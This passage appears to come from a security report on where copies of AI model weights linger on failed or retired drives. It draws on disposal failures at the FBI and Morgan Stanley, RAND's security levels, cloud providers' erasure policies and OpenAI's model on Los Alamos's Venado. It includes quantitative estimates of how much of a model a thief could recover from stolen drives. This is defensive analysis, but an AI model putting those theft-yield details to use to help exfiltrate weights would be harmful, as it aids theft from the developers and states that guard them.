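These cases are almost twenty years old, but a recent one at the FBI is very similar. The bureau sends old computers and drives from its headquarters and 36 field offices to a central facility, where contractors degauss, shred or disintegrate the media. The contract is worth $21.6 million, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Media Destruction Services Contract* (2025). Auditors reviewing the contract noticed problems with the drives awaiting destruction. They considered these urgent enough to issue a separate warning, the office's *Notification of Concerns Identified in the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Inventory Management* (2024).

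The FBI tracked computers by a property label on the case, so it stopped tracking a drive once someone removed it. Field offices did not always state how many loose drives they were sending, so the facility receiving them could not check whether all of them had arrived. If a computer arrived without a drive, staff did not ask why.

Loose drives were also the last to be destroyed. In October 2023 the auditors found a container that had been waiting since January 2022. Its wrapping was torn, and it held open boxes of drives marked Secret. The building had 395 people with active access, including contractors from at least 17 companies. A camera near the destruction area did not work, and a supervisor and a contractor confirmed that they would not know if someone took drives from a pallet.

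The FBI had no records that could rule out a theft, though the inspector general did not report one. The FBI agreed to have offices enter each extracted drive in its tracking system by serial number before shipping it, and it installed a locked cage.

A supercomputer creates the same problem on a larger scale. A laboratory's property system may list a rack or a node as one item, and the drives inside become separate items only when a technician removes them. Each drive should get its own record at that point.

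### Morgan Stanley's moving company

The best-documented failure involves customer data, not classified information. In 2016 Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm closed two data centers and hired a moving company to remove about 4,900 devices, including 53 storage arrays that held about 1,000 hard drives. The moving company had no experience destroying data and was supposed to use a specialist firm to wipe the devices and log each one in a database that the bank could read.

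Early in the job, the moving company dropped the specialist and began selling drives to another firm, which believed they had already been wiped. The database entries and certificates of destruction stopped. The new buyer issued "certificates of indemnification", in which it confirmed only that it had taken possession of the drives. The moving company emailed these to the bank and called them certificates of destruction. Nobody at the bank read them closely enough to notice the difference, and the bank kept paying for wiping although no one was doing it.

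In October 2017, almost a year after the job ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed the bank to say that he had bought some of its drives in an online auction and could read its data. By 2021 the bank had obtained another fourteen drives from a later buyer, and thirteen of them together held at least 140,000 pieces of personal information. Most of the drives were still missing in 2022, according to an SEC order from that year.

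Spreading the arrays' data over many disks did not make the fourteen recovered drives safe, though those drives may have come from the same array.

The evidence for the bank's backup tapes is even weaker. About 8,000 tapes went to the same unapproved buyer. The bank's only proof that they were destroyed is an email from that firm, sent about 18 months later, saying that another company had burned them. The email included no certificate. The bank's own rules required the vendor to destroy each tape within 24 hours of receiving it, random checks of the destroyed tapes, and a certificate naming the method.

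The bank later discovered another loss itself, but too late to recover the devices. After retiring about 500 storage devices from its branch offices in 2019, it compared its records and found that 42 devices were missing, including some retired earlier. The devices could encrypt data, but the bank did not turn encryption on until 2018, and even then a manufacturer's flaw left older data unencrypted.

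SEC (2022) announced that the bank had agreed to pay $35 million to settle the case, which affected about 15 million customers, without admitting or denying the findings. A weapons laboratory would probably not hire a moving company to destroy its drives, but it could make the same mistake of accepting a certificate without checking it. A certificate is useful only if someone compares its serial numbers with the laboratory's own list, and ideally that person also watched the drives go into the machine.

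## Where copies of AI model weights remain on retired hardware

To check its destruction records, an AI company needs a list of every drive that ever held its model weights. This list is harder to make than the one for a weapons computer, because a company copies a finished model to every cluster that tests, improves or runs it, while the files of a weapon simulation mostly stay on one machine and its shared file systems.

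AI data centers contain parts familiar from supercomputers. NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239 describes how supercomputers have shaped the design of AI data centers and compares the two in areas such as hardware, software and data storage.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, is the usual starting point for protecting weights. It covers five settings: training, research, a company's internal use, public services, and installations that another organization runs at its own site. Copies of the weights can remain on hardware used in any of these settings.

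### From training to service

The first copies of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, appear when the training program saves checkpoints. Each node may write its share of each checkpoint to a local flash drive before it is copied to shared storage, as on Sierra. If nobody erases these drives, the last share may remain on a node long after training ends.

Copies may also go from shared storage to a second data center or a tape archive. Backups can have weaker protection than the originals. RAND gives the example of Uber, which kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment that attackers exploited.

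After training, engineers copy the weights to clusters for evaluation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Each fine-tuning run produces another version of the weights, with its own checkpoints. Researchers may make temporary copies for an experiment and forget them. Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI companies, said in the talk *Security* that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to increasingly confine them to data centers.

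Serving a model to customers creates more copies of its weights. An inference server, which runs the finished model to answer requests, loads the weights into its accelerators' memory, though a very large model may be spread over several servers. Each server may also keep the weights on a local drive so that it can restart without fetching terabytes over the network. Some serving software moves data from long conversations onto local flash, so the same drive may hold traces of what users typed.

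Accelerator memory is DRAM, so the weights in it fade after the power goes off. They are less safe if the accelerator stays on and passes to another user. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let a malicious program extract another program's data from GPU memory, possibly including model weights.

Large cloud companies replace their accelerators as soon as a new generation arrives but move the old ones to other work, according to McIntosh-Smith, a researcher quoted in ITPro's *The long goodnight*. If the servers move with their drives inside, cached weights could pass to a team that doesn't know they are there.

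| Place | What it may keep | Who may have the hardware later |
|---|---|---|
| Training nodes' local drives | Shares of recent checkpoints | Another team, if the node gets new work |
| Checkpoint storage | Many checkpoints, in pieces | The storage owner |
| Backup site or tape archive | Whole checkpoints or finished weights | The company or a storage contractor |
| Evaluation and fine-tuning clusters | Whole models and their variants | The company or a cloud provider |
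| Researchers' computers | Temporary copies | Employees |
| Inference servers' drives | A whole model or a large share; perhaps user data | The company or a cloud provider |
| Accelerator memory | Weights in use, lost without power | The vendor, if the part fails |
| Transfer drives | Whole models | Couriers and recipients |
| Failed drives and used spares | Whatever the drive held in service | The vendor, unless the owner keeps them |
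| A customer's own site | Whole models | The customer |

### How large the copies are

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 2 bytes per parameter. Companies often store parameters less precisely to save memory, and at 4 bits each the same model takes up 500 GB. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would accept a 4-bit copy, because such versions still perform decently.

A checkpoint for resuming training is several times larger. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for every parameter. One is of its recent gradients, which show how changing the parameter would affect the model's error, and the other is of their squares. Many programs also keep a more precise copy of each weight, because the tiny changes made at each step would disappear through rounding in a 2-byte number. The bytes per parameter are

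2 (working weight) + 4 (precise weight) + 4 (average gradient) + 4 (average squared gradient) = 14

At 14 bytes per parameter, a training checkpoint for a model with one trillion parameters takes up 14 TB. Real checkpoints can be smaller, since a program can recreate the working weights from the more precise copy or store the optimizer's running averages in fewer bytes.

Some hard disks now exceed 30 TB, and an LTO-9 tape cartridge holds 18 TB before compression. A single forgotten disk or backup tape could therefore contain everything an attacker needs to run a model, along with the saved state for continuing its training.

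### How many checkpoints stay on the drives

Suppose that training lasts 90 days and the program saves a checkpoint every hour. The total is

90 × 24 × 14 TB = 30,240 TB

Few companies would want to keep 30 PB for one run. A company that keeps only the last three saves and one from each day would have at most 93 checkpoints, or about 1.3 PB. Both the hourly interval and the retention rule are assumptions. A cluster with frequent failures may need to save every few minutes, and a company short of storage may keep only a handful of checkpoints.

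Data from deleted checkpoints may also remain on the drive. During a training run, new checkpoints overwrite many of the old ones. This overwriting may stop when the run ends, so the last few checkpoints are the most likely to survive. They are also the most valuable, because they are closest to the finished model.

Recording when each drive entered and left the storage system would help, because a drive that failed in the first week of training holds a barely trained model, while one that failed in the last week may hold part of a very good one.

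### What a thief would gain from one drive

Storage systems usually stripe large files, which means cutting them into chunks and spreading the chunks over many drives so that the drives can work at the same time. If a system divides one checkpoint evenly over 1,000 drives, each drive gets

14 TB / 1,000 = 14 GB

Only 2 GB of the data on this drive is working weights, covering one billion of the model's trillion parameters. If the data were split into 4 MB chunks, the drive would hold 3,500 of them, and the map showing where each chunk belongs would probably be on a different server. Someone who stole only this drive couldn't run the model.

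A thief could still get useful information from the drive. Checkpoint files often include the names and dimensions of a model's layers, and RAND notes that the structure of the weights might reveal the architecture. Training code and settings may be on nearby drives. RAND (2026) later extended its framework to the algorithmic insights behind a model, which a thief could use without the weights.

How much of a model a thief needs is uncertain. RAND doubts that 1% of the weights would be meaningfully useful, but warns that this may change. It suggests that 25% might provide dangerous capabilities, because many models use a "mixture of experts", in which different parts of the network handle different inputs. Ten of the 1,000 drives would supply 1% of a checkpoint, and 250 would supply 25%. However, a random quarter of the chunks would probably be much less useful than a quarter of the experts,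 because every layer would have gaps.

Keeping many checkpoints weakens the protection from striping. Suppose that the company keeps one checkpoint from each of the last 30 days and that the storage system distributes each one independently. A single drive then has pieces covering about

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^30 ≈ 3%

of the parameters, 30 times as much as from one checkpoint. The pieces come from different days, but weights usually change slowly near the end of training, so an attacker might be able to combine them. If the system always puts the same part of the model on the same drive, the share stays at 0.1%.

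Redundant data that protects against drive failures can also help a thief. If a system arranges its drives in groups of ten and can rebuild each group's contents from any eight, a thief needs only eight drives from every group to recover the whole checkpoint.

| What the thief has | Amount of data | Share of the model | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drive from checkpoint storage | 14 GB | 0.1% | Clues to the architecture |
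| One training node's drive, if 125 nodes share a save | 112 GB | 0.8% | Much the same |
| 10 drives from checkpoint storage | 140 GB | 1% | Doubtful |
| 250 drives from checkpoint storage | 3.5 TB | 25% | Uncertain, with gaps in every layer |
| All 1,000 drives, or one backup tape | 14 TB | 100% | Running the model and resuming its training |
| One inference server's drive | 0.5–2 TB | 100% | Running or fine-tuning the model |

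The sizes in the table are for one checkpoint without redundant data, and the last row assumes the model fits on one server. The table also assumes the thief can read the drives, which requires the key if the company encrypted the weights before writing them to the drives.

The inference server's drive is the most dangerous item for its size. Its files are ready to load, so a thief doesn't have to reassemble them from chunks. According to RAND, abusing stolen weights further requires only the model's architecture and computing power, which it estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Training the same model could cost far more; RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The owner of the weights also could not monitor how the thief used them or cut off access.

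### Failed drives and rented machines

Routine drive failures make inference drives an even larger share of the risk. If 10,000 inference servers each have one drive with a full copy of the model and 1% of the drives fail each year, technicians will remove 100 complete copies a year. At the same failure rate, checkpoint storage with 1,000 drives would lose ten a year, which together would hold 1% of a checkpoint.

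A company that concentrates on securing its training cluster could be protecting the less dangerous drives. Failed drives from inference servers are removed while the model is in service and most valuable, whereas a server retired after five years may hold a model its owner replaced long ago. Used spares can also hold older models, so each drive's record should list every model it has stored.

Copies on rented machines are harder to trace because the cloud company owns the drives. The customer can delete files and end the rental, but normally can't remove a drive or watch its destruction. Many cloud services store data on a remote system that moves it between drives without notice, so the customer may not know which serial numbers to ask about.

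RAND accepts standard cloud data centers for its lowest security level but recommends dedicated devices for weights at higher levels. It suspects that standard cloud services could not meet the requirements for protection against leading state-backed hackers. These recommendations are meant to secure models in use, but dedicated devices would also make retirement easier, because the company would have a fixed list of machines to ask about.

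### What RAND recommends about disposal

RAND calls waste disposal a common way to get at sensitive systems, and writes that storage devices thrown away without being wiped or destroyed give an attacker an "easy and low-risk opportunity". It also warns that training checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies of the weights may survive without anyone knowing about them.

RAND describes five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The only explicit disposal measure in its recommendations is shredding work-related printouts, at SL2.

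RAND's security levels include rules for drives by incorporating other standards. SL3 includes NIST Special Publication 800-171, which requires government contractors to sanitize or destroy media with controlled information before disposal or reuse. SL4 adds the controls for the most sensitive unclassified data in government cloud services, and SL5 adds protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information. A security team using only RAND's summary tables could easily miss the disposal rules in these standards.

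Several of RAND's other measures would help indirectly:

- At SL2, companies encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a key management system. They also either prevent unauthorized copies or regularly search the network for them, although a search can't find weights on an unplugged drive in a cupboard.
- At SL3, weights stay in a small number of centrally managed locations. Several people have to approve each full copy, and the company records it. Those records would be a good start for an inventory of drives.
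- At SL5, nobody can recover a lost key to the weights. Destroying a key would then be much more convincing, because there should be no forgotten backup of it.

RAND also recommends that, at SL4, hardware limit a protected system's total output each year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year. A technician who removes one unencrypted inference drive holding the full weights takes as much data as this limit would allow out in 20 years.

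At SL5, one option is to keep the weights on a completely isolated network. RAND requires several people to approve anything that leaves, explicitly including hard drives. Information may leave only on devices that can hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, or 20 GB for the imaginary model. Taken literally, this rule would keep almost every modern drive inside until staff had destroyed it. But RAND evidently wrote the rule for data transfers, and does not explain how to apply it to broken or retired equipment.

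### Later work on the highest security level

The March 2026 first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. It adapts a large NIST catalog of security controls for use by AI companies, concentrating on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and accelerators with new security features. The draft has no section on media protection, the part of the NIST catalog that covers sanitizing and disposing of storage.

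This gap in the draft's scope doesn't mean that Thiergart and colleagues consider disposal unimportant. They state that SL5 will need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and they plan to map their requirements to Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's level for secret data in the cloud. But some disposal decisions also have to be made early, because a company can't encrypt drives that have already failed, or easily renegotiate a maintenance contract under which the vendor takes them away. The draft has a section on purchase contracts for accelerators and shielded racks, and those contracts could also specify who keeps failed drives.

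NIST's control on protecting equipment against tampering covers the equipment's whole life, including disposal. Thiergart and colleagues add guidance asking chip makers to apply this protection throughout an accelerator's development, and they name the design, manufacturing and integration phases but not disposal.

Following the draft would also create new media to destroy. It limits the bandwidth of each "weight enclave", the isolated area that holds the weights, to stop anyone from sending them out over a network. Larger transfers between sites must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which distant sites train together by exchanging gradients daily on physical media. For the imaginary model, one set of gradients at 2 bytes per parameter is 2 TB. Two sites that each sent one drive a day would make 730 shipments a year. The draft calls for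 physical safeguards during these transfers but has no rule for what happens to the drives afterwards.

Other parts of the draft would reduce the risk from retired hardware. Anyone without the top internal clearance, including a vendor's technician, would need a continuous escort, and the company would log everything the visitor did. Weights would reach each accelerator encrypted, and only the accelerator could decrypt them. If that worked, an inference server's drive would never hold a readable copy. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial accelerators do not fully meet these requirements, and that their makers do not design against physical attacks.

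In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could use proven technology to build data centers for running SL5 models. The summary emphasizes one-way data links, strict separation between parts of the system and mathematical proofs that key components behave correctly. It does not mention what happens to the hardware after it is retired.

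### Government guidance and company commitments

The clearest instruction is in a short section on decommissioning in the US Department of Defense's guide to managing cybersecurity risks in AI systems (DoD 2025). Under the guide, disposal must account for the model's weights, data, test results and software containers as well as the computers, and must follow NSA's Policy Manual 9-12, which also covers classified disks. The guide applies to AI systems that the department operates or that contractors operate for it, but it does not bind an AI company's commercial data centers.

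For cloud systems, DoD treats destroying the encryption keys as the way to destroy stored data. This seems to conflict with NSA's manual, which offers no software method for hard disks or flash. The intent may be that the customer destroys the keys when the service ends and the cloud company destroys the drives when it retires them. The DoD guide's short section on decommissioning does not specify this, so a contract should.

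NSA has also led work on AI data security guidance for a wider audience. According to Verity Systems' *New NSA-led AI report recommends secure data erasure for retired storage devices*, the guidance recommends securely erasing storage used for AI data when an organization retires it, and cites NIST's sanitization guideline. Verity sells destruction equipment, so it has an interest in publicizing the advice. If its account is right, a private company following the guidance could purge and reuse drives that a Defense Department office would have to destroy.

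AI companies' own commitments have tended to address security in general. RAND reported in 2024 that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures. Companies have since revised such policies. A current one is worth checking for a rule on failed drives and retired storage, because a promise to protect weights from theft doesn't show whether the company tracks that hardware.

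Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, for contributing to the SL5 draft, but note that the two do not necessarily endorse everything in it. Their involvement suggests that both companies take theft by foreign states seriously, but it is not evidence of how the companies dispose of drives.

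### Whether anyone has stolen weights this way

There seems to be no publicly known case of anyone recovering a company's secret model weights from discarded hardware. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time: Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Both appear to have spread from people who already had access to the files rather than from old drives.

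RAND illustrates its warning about waste disposal with attacks that did not involve stealing waste. In one, a mechanic allegedly plugged in a USB device as part of the Stuxnet operation against Iran. In the other, attackers posed as janitors to install keyloggers at a bank. Elsewhere, RAND notes multiple cases in which companies threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data. Discarded drives are therefore a well-established route to ordinary data, though unproven as a route to model weights.

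The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring. A thief who found usable weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the company might never learn that a drive was missing. Morgan Stanley discovered its problem because an honest buyer emailed. Many of the accelerators behind recent models are only a few years old, so many of their servers have probably not been retired yet.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

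Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, already holds model weights from a commercial AI company. It was built with NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips and started work in 2024. In its first year, researchers used it to study subjects such as materials, disease treatment and the resilience of energy grids, according to ExecutiveGov.

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that Venado would move to a classified network and serve researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. ExecutiveGov dates the move to early 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* described a plan to work with Microsoft to install o1 or another o-series reasoning model on the machine. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running o3. NNSA (2025) announced the deployment the same day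 and said it was for national security research.

The simplest way to move OpenAI's weights onto the classified network, which has no internet connection, would have been to deliver them on encrypted drives, though the laboratory could also have used a controlled one-way transfer system. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a model as large as the imaginary one would fit on a single portable drive. Either method can leave extra copies, on the delivery drives or on the servers that checked and forwarded the files.

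A drive that failed and was removed from Venado in 2024 held unclassified research and, according to the published timeline, no copy of o3. A drive removed after the machine joined the classified network may hold OpenAI's weights, classified data or both. The laboratory therefore needs to log the exact day of the switch, because "early 2025" is too vague for sorting failed drives.

The later drives would count as classified, so OpenAI could not expect to get them back or send its own staff to erase them, and would have to rely on the laboratory's records of their destruction. The weights would probably still be better protected than at an ordinary customer's site, because the laboratory has its own reasons to destroy the drives. Those reasons will also last longer than OpenAI's, since weapon data has no set declassification date, while OpenAI's interest in keeping o3 secret should fade as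 newer models replace it.

Using the model creates further classified data. Researchers' questions and the model's answers may remain in logs or caches on the servers. If the laboratories fine-tuned a model on weapon data, the new weights could contain some of that data in a form that is hard to inspect, so staff would have to treat the weights as classified. OpenAI could not take those weights back to improve its commercial models. It also might not get back the drives it used to deliver the original model, once someone had connected them to a classified machine.

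## Applying weapons-laboratory practice to AI clusters

The rules for classified disks at Los Alamos also protect OpenAI's weights on Venado, but a commercial AI company has to choose its own rules. Most of the weapons laboratories' practices would work in an ordinary AI data center, though a few would not be worthwhile there. A company that rents its machines can't carry out many of the steps itself.

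### Inventory and failed parts

The inventory carries over, except that each drive's entry lists the models it has stored rather than a classification level. An AI company can worry less about small firmware chips. On a classified machine, a 4 MB flash chip matters because it might hold a password or the layout of a secret network. The same chip is far too small to hold a useful part of a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 500 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. The 8 GB flash chip in some management controllers could hold 1.6% of that model, but serving software does not need to write weights there. Resetting the controllers and changing the passwords is probably enough, unless the company suspects that an insider has hidden something.

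The laboratories' refusal to return failed drives also makes sense for AI companies, and it is cheap. A cluster of 12,500 servers, each with eight accelerators and eight solid-state drives, has 100,000 of each. If 1% of the drives fail each year and a new one costs $1,000, keeping the failed drives costs at most $1 million a year in lost warranty credit.

Accelerators differ because vendors expect failed ones back. If a company has 100,000 accelerators, 3% fail each year, and a replacement costs $25,000, keeping all the failed units would cost up to $75 million a year. These prices and failure rates are assumptions, but the two totals are so far apart that better figures would hardly change the conclusion. An accelerator's main memory is volatile, and a failed unit on its way to the vendor normally goes without power for much longer than the one hour NSA specifies.

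The weapons laboratories' terms for returning circuit boards to vendors are a good model for accelerators. The vendor supplies a statement of volatility, and security staff check what the remaining chips could have stored before the part is returned. A small risk remains that months of serving a single model will leave a lasting imprint in an accelerator's memory. Decryption keys could become a larger risk. The March 2026 draft standard for the highest AI security level would have future accelerators store a key for decrypting weights, which a dead unit may be unable to erase. The company would then want each accelerator to have its own key, so that a key recovered from one returned unit could not decrypt weights meant for the others.

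### Removing 100,000 drives

Dismantling an AI cluster is simpler than dismantling Sierra if technicians can pull the drives from bays at the front of each server without opening the case. Some servers also have a small boot drive on the motherboard, so staff should still open one server from each delivery to check.

Pulling 100,000 drives takes about 1,670 hours at one minute per drive. Scanning each drive twice, once when it goes into a locked bin and once at the destruction machine, adds about 560 hours at ten seconds per scan. Ten people could do both in about six weeks.

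The shredder Oak Ridge hired is rated for 3,500 drives a day, and at that rate the job would take about 29 days. At the 1,060 a day Oak Ridge actually averaged, it would take 94 working days, or a little over four months. Grinding flash to 2 mm would be slower. If a fine disintegrator handled 500 drives a day, one machine would need 200 working days, so the company would probably want several.

The drives are a small part of what the cluster is worth. Suppose that each server costs $300,000 new, without its drives:

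| Resale price as a share of the price when new | 12,500 servers without drives | 100,000 drives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,875 million | $50 million |
| 10% | $375 million | $10 million |
| 1.6%, as for Cheyenne | $60 million | $1.6 million |

In each row the drives account for less than 3% of the total. A company that destroys the drives can still sell the servers, as NCAR did with Cheyenne's racks. The buyer has to install new drives unless the servers start over the network, but one drive per server would cost only $12.5 million.

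The case for destroying drives is weaker if they hold their value better than servers. If the servers fell to 1.6% of their original price, as Cheyenne did, while a shortage kept used drives at half of theirs, the servers would be worth $60 million and the drives $50 million. Shredding the drives would then destroy almost half the resale value, and an owner with only old models on them would have a good reason to erase them instead.

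Of the laboratories' practices, record-keeping costs the least to adopt. A computer can match 100,000 serial numbers against a destruction log in seconds. Scanning the drives is the expensive part, but the company needs to do that anyway to know whether a drive has gone missing.

### What the large cloud operators do

Many AI companies run their models in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the operators' disposal rules often determine what happens to a drive that holds model weights.

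In *The future of media sanitization at Google*, Pescitelli (2025) announced that from November 2025 Google would begin relying entirely on cryptographic erasure for its storage media instead of overwriting. He called the old method "brute force disk erase" and said that the size and complexity of modern drives had made it unsustainable. Under that method, as Google described it in May 2024, staff overwrote each retired drive with zeros, verified the result in several steps, and crushed or shredded any drive they could not erase.

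The old checks led Google to destroy a significant number of drives each year, according to Pescitelli. Deleting keys lets the company reuse more drives. He says Google independently verifies that the keys are deleted, but he gives no details an outsider could check. Deleting keys can work even on a failed drive if the keys are stored elsewhere, which is an advantage over the drive's own erase command.

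Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is less specific. Its *Data Center Controls* states that AWS tracks its equipment in a central inventory, treats customers' storage media as critical, and retires them using techniques from NIST's sanitization guideline. AWS keeps media that have held customer data under its control until they have been sanitized. This is close to the laboratories' rule on failed drives, but it would allow AWS to return or sell a drive after sanitizing it. Outside auditors may test how AWS disposes of media, depending on the certification.

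Microsoft returns failed drives to their manufacturers only after securely erasing or destroying them. On its customer page, the company promises to completely overwrite the data on such drives. It presumably destroys drives with dead circuit boards, since they can't be overwritten.

The same page states that retired drives will be purged or destroyed under NIST's guideline. Microsoft's guidance on data center assets also lists clearing, the weakest grade. *Understand subprocessor offboarding* sets a stricter rule for Microsoft's contractors, who must burn or shred any digital media holding customer information they are required to destroy.

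All three companies therefore have real disposal programs, and their customers' forgotten drives are much less likely to end up in an online auction than Morgan Stanley's were. None of them promises on these pages to destroy every drive, as NSA does. The companies are also describing their own procedures, and the audit results aren't public. A customer with ordinary business data can reasonably accept that. For a company trying to protect an unreleased model from a foreign state, "techniques detailed in NIST 800-88" is too vague, because those techniques range from overwriting a drive to destroying it in a furnace.

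### When someone else owns the machine

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerator memory, notes that companies tend to train models on uniform, purpose-built clusters but serve them from rented accelerators and shared data centers in many places. The weights on these serving machines stay the same over millions of requests. Because the serving hardware is rented and spread out, an AI company may have a good list of its training drives but a poor one of its inference drives, even though the inference drives are more likely to hold a complete model.

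Deleting a file from rented storage starts a process that can take months. Google commits to removing deleted customer data within about 180 days. It may first hold the data for a recovery period of up to 30 days. Deletion from active systems generally takes about two months, and backups expire within six months. Microsoft keeps a customer's data for 90 days after a subscription ends, then deletes it within another 90. Customers can shorten the exposure by encrypting model weights with a key they control and destroying that key on the day they delete the files.

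A customer can also overwrite its own rented disk before giving it up. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* explains that such writes pass through to the underlying storage, and that the next customer gets a volume that is blank or filled with random-looking data. This stops another tenant from reading the weights. It gives less protection against someone who takes the physical flash drive, because old copies of the data may survive an overwrite.

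Large customers can negotiate for more. Security guidance from the UK's Ministry of Justice calls for procedures agreed with the cloud provider, including a chain of custody, destruction of keys or a software erase, and then degaussing, shredding, burning or pulverizing. An AI company that rents thousands of servers has at least as much bargaining power as a government ministry. It could ask for drives that no other customer uses, a list of their serial numbers, and notice whenever a technician removes one. It would also need to specify shredding or burning, because degaussing does not erase flash memory.

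A customer can get these terms much more easily before signing the lease. Afterwards, the operator may no longer know which drives held that customer's data.

### How long weights stay sensitive

A weapon design can stay secret for many decades, but model weights lose commercial value much sooner, once anyone can download a model about as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

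If the gap stays near 93 days, a server retired after five years with its original model still on the drive holds weights that lost their lead more than four and a half years earlier. Shredding that drive would do nothing to protect the company's competitive position.

Drives that fail in service, however, need to be destroyed sooner at an AI company than at a weapons laboratory. A laboratory can store failed drives in a locked room and destroy them every three months, because the delay makes little difference to a secret that lasts for decades. But an AI model's lead lasts only about three months, so a drive that fails soon after the model's release could sit in the storeroom for the entire period when it is most worth stealing. With 1,000 failures a year, the example cluster would produce about 19 failed drives a week, few enough to destroy weekly.

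Some model weights stay sensitive for longer. Public benchmarks compare models that outsiders can use, so they can't show when open-weight models will catch up with one that a company has never released. An average score can also hide a longer lead in one dangerous skill. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. If a company withholds a model because it could help someone build a biological weapon, developers of open-weight models may withhold comparable models for the same reason, and the lead might never close.

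Old weights can also reveal information that a better public model does not, such as personal information memorized from the training data or details of an architecture the company still uses.

The old Department of Energy practice of labeling each storage medium with the most restrictive information it had held would suit AI clusters well. A company could sort drives by the most sensitive model they had stored, then purge and reuse those that had held only released models with open-weight equivalents and destroy any that had held an unreleased or dangerous model. A drive with no reliable history would have to be destroyed, which is another reason to keep the inventory up to date.

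### Destroying keys or destroying drives

Encryption is the easiest protection to apply across a whole cluster. If the company encrypts the weights before storing them and keeps the key on a separate server, someone who steals a drive gets only ciphertext, even if the company hasn't yet destroyed the key. An ordinary thief has no practical way to decrypt it, so shredding the drive adds little protection unless some weights reached it unencrypted.

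A state may already have the encryption key, perhaps because its hackers copied it from the key server months earlier or recruited an employee with access. Destroying the company's copies of the key would then not protect the data, but shredding the drives would still leave the state with no ciphertext to decrypt. If an agent instead copied a drive during shipping, shredding the original would be too late, but destroying the key may stop the state from ever reading the copy.

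| Situation | Key destruction | Shredding |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a drive from the storeroom | Protects the weights | Comes too late |
| A drive is missing from the inventory | Protects the weights | Cannot reach the drive |
| A forgotten backup holds the same encrypted file | Protects the weights | Cannot reach the backup |
| Someone has already copied the key | Fails | Protects the weights on that drive |
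| The encryption has a hidden fault | May fail | Protects the weights on that drive |
| Serving software wrote an unencrypted copy | Fails | Protects the weights on that drive |

Unlike the weapons laboratories' methods, key destruction also works on copies that nobody can find. But it works only if every copy is encrypted with keys that the company can identify and completely destroy. The last row of the table shows a common way this fails. An inference server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and if a program caches the decrypted weights on a local drive, that copy can be read without the key.

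The short life of most weights also helps encryption, because the cipher has to hold for a few years instead of fifty. A future breakthrough in decryption is therefore a minor concern for a released model.

A company worried about state attackers should destroy the encryption keys first and then shred the drives. It can erase the keys from every server in a day, whereas the example cluster's last drive would not be shredded until weeks or months later. If used drives sell for 10% of their purchase price, shredding all 100,000 gives up $10 million in sales, plus the cost of the work. That is well below the training costs RAND cited for models that are now old, so it is a modest price for protecting an unreleased model. Destroying the keys alone seems enough for models with open-weight equivalents.

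### Copies that a company has to keep

A retirement plan also has to leave some copies of model weights intact. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included keeping the option of making old models available again and concern for the models' possible welfare.

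This commitment conflicts very little with destroying retired drives. Ten models with a trillion parameters each, at 2 TB per model, would fit on two LTO-9 tapes, and even several sets of tapes would fit in a small safe. A company can keep the tapes and destroy all 100,000 drives from the cluster. If the archive uses the same encryption key as the working copies, destroying that key also makes the archive unreadable. Staff should therefore re-encrypt the archived weights under a new key and test that they can read them before destroying the old key.

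The archive is the part of an AI company that most resembles a weapons laboratory. It holds complete models indefinitely, including any dangerous ones, and a few tapes are easy to carry. It should have a named custodian, two-person access and regular counts of the tapes. The company should also decide who would take over or destroy the archive if the company failed, because a bankruptcy court might otherwise treat the weights as an asset to sell.

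Lawsuits can stop destruction. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, courts can penalize a party that should have preserved electronic information for a case but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps. In May 2025 a federal court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Such logs may be on the same inference server drives as the weights. A dispute over training data could also make checkpoints or data sets evidence.

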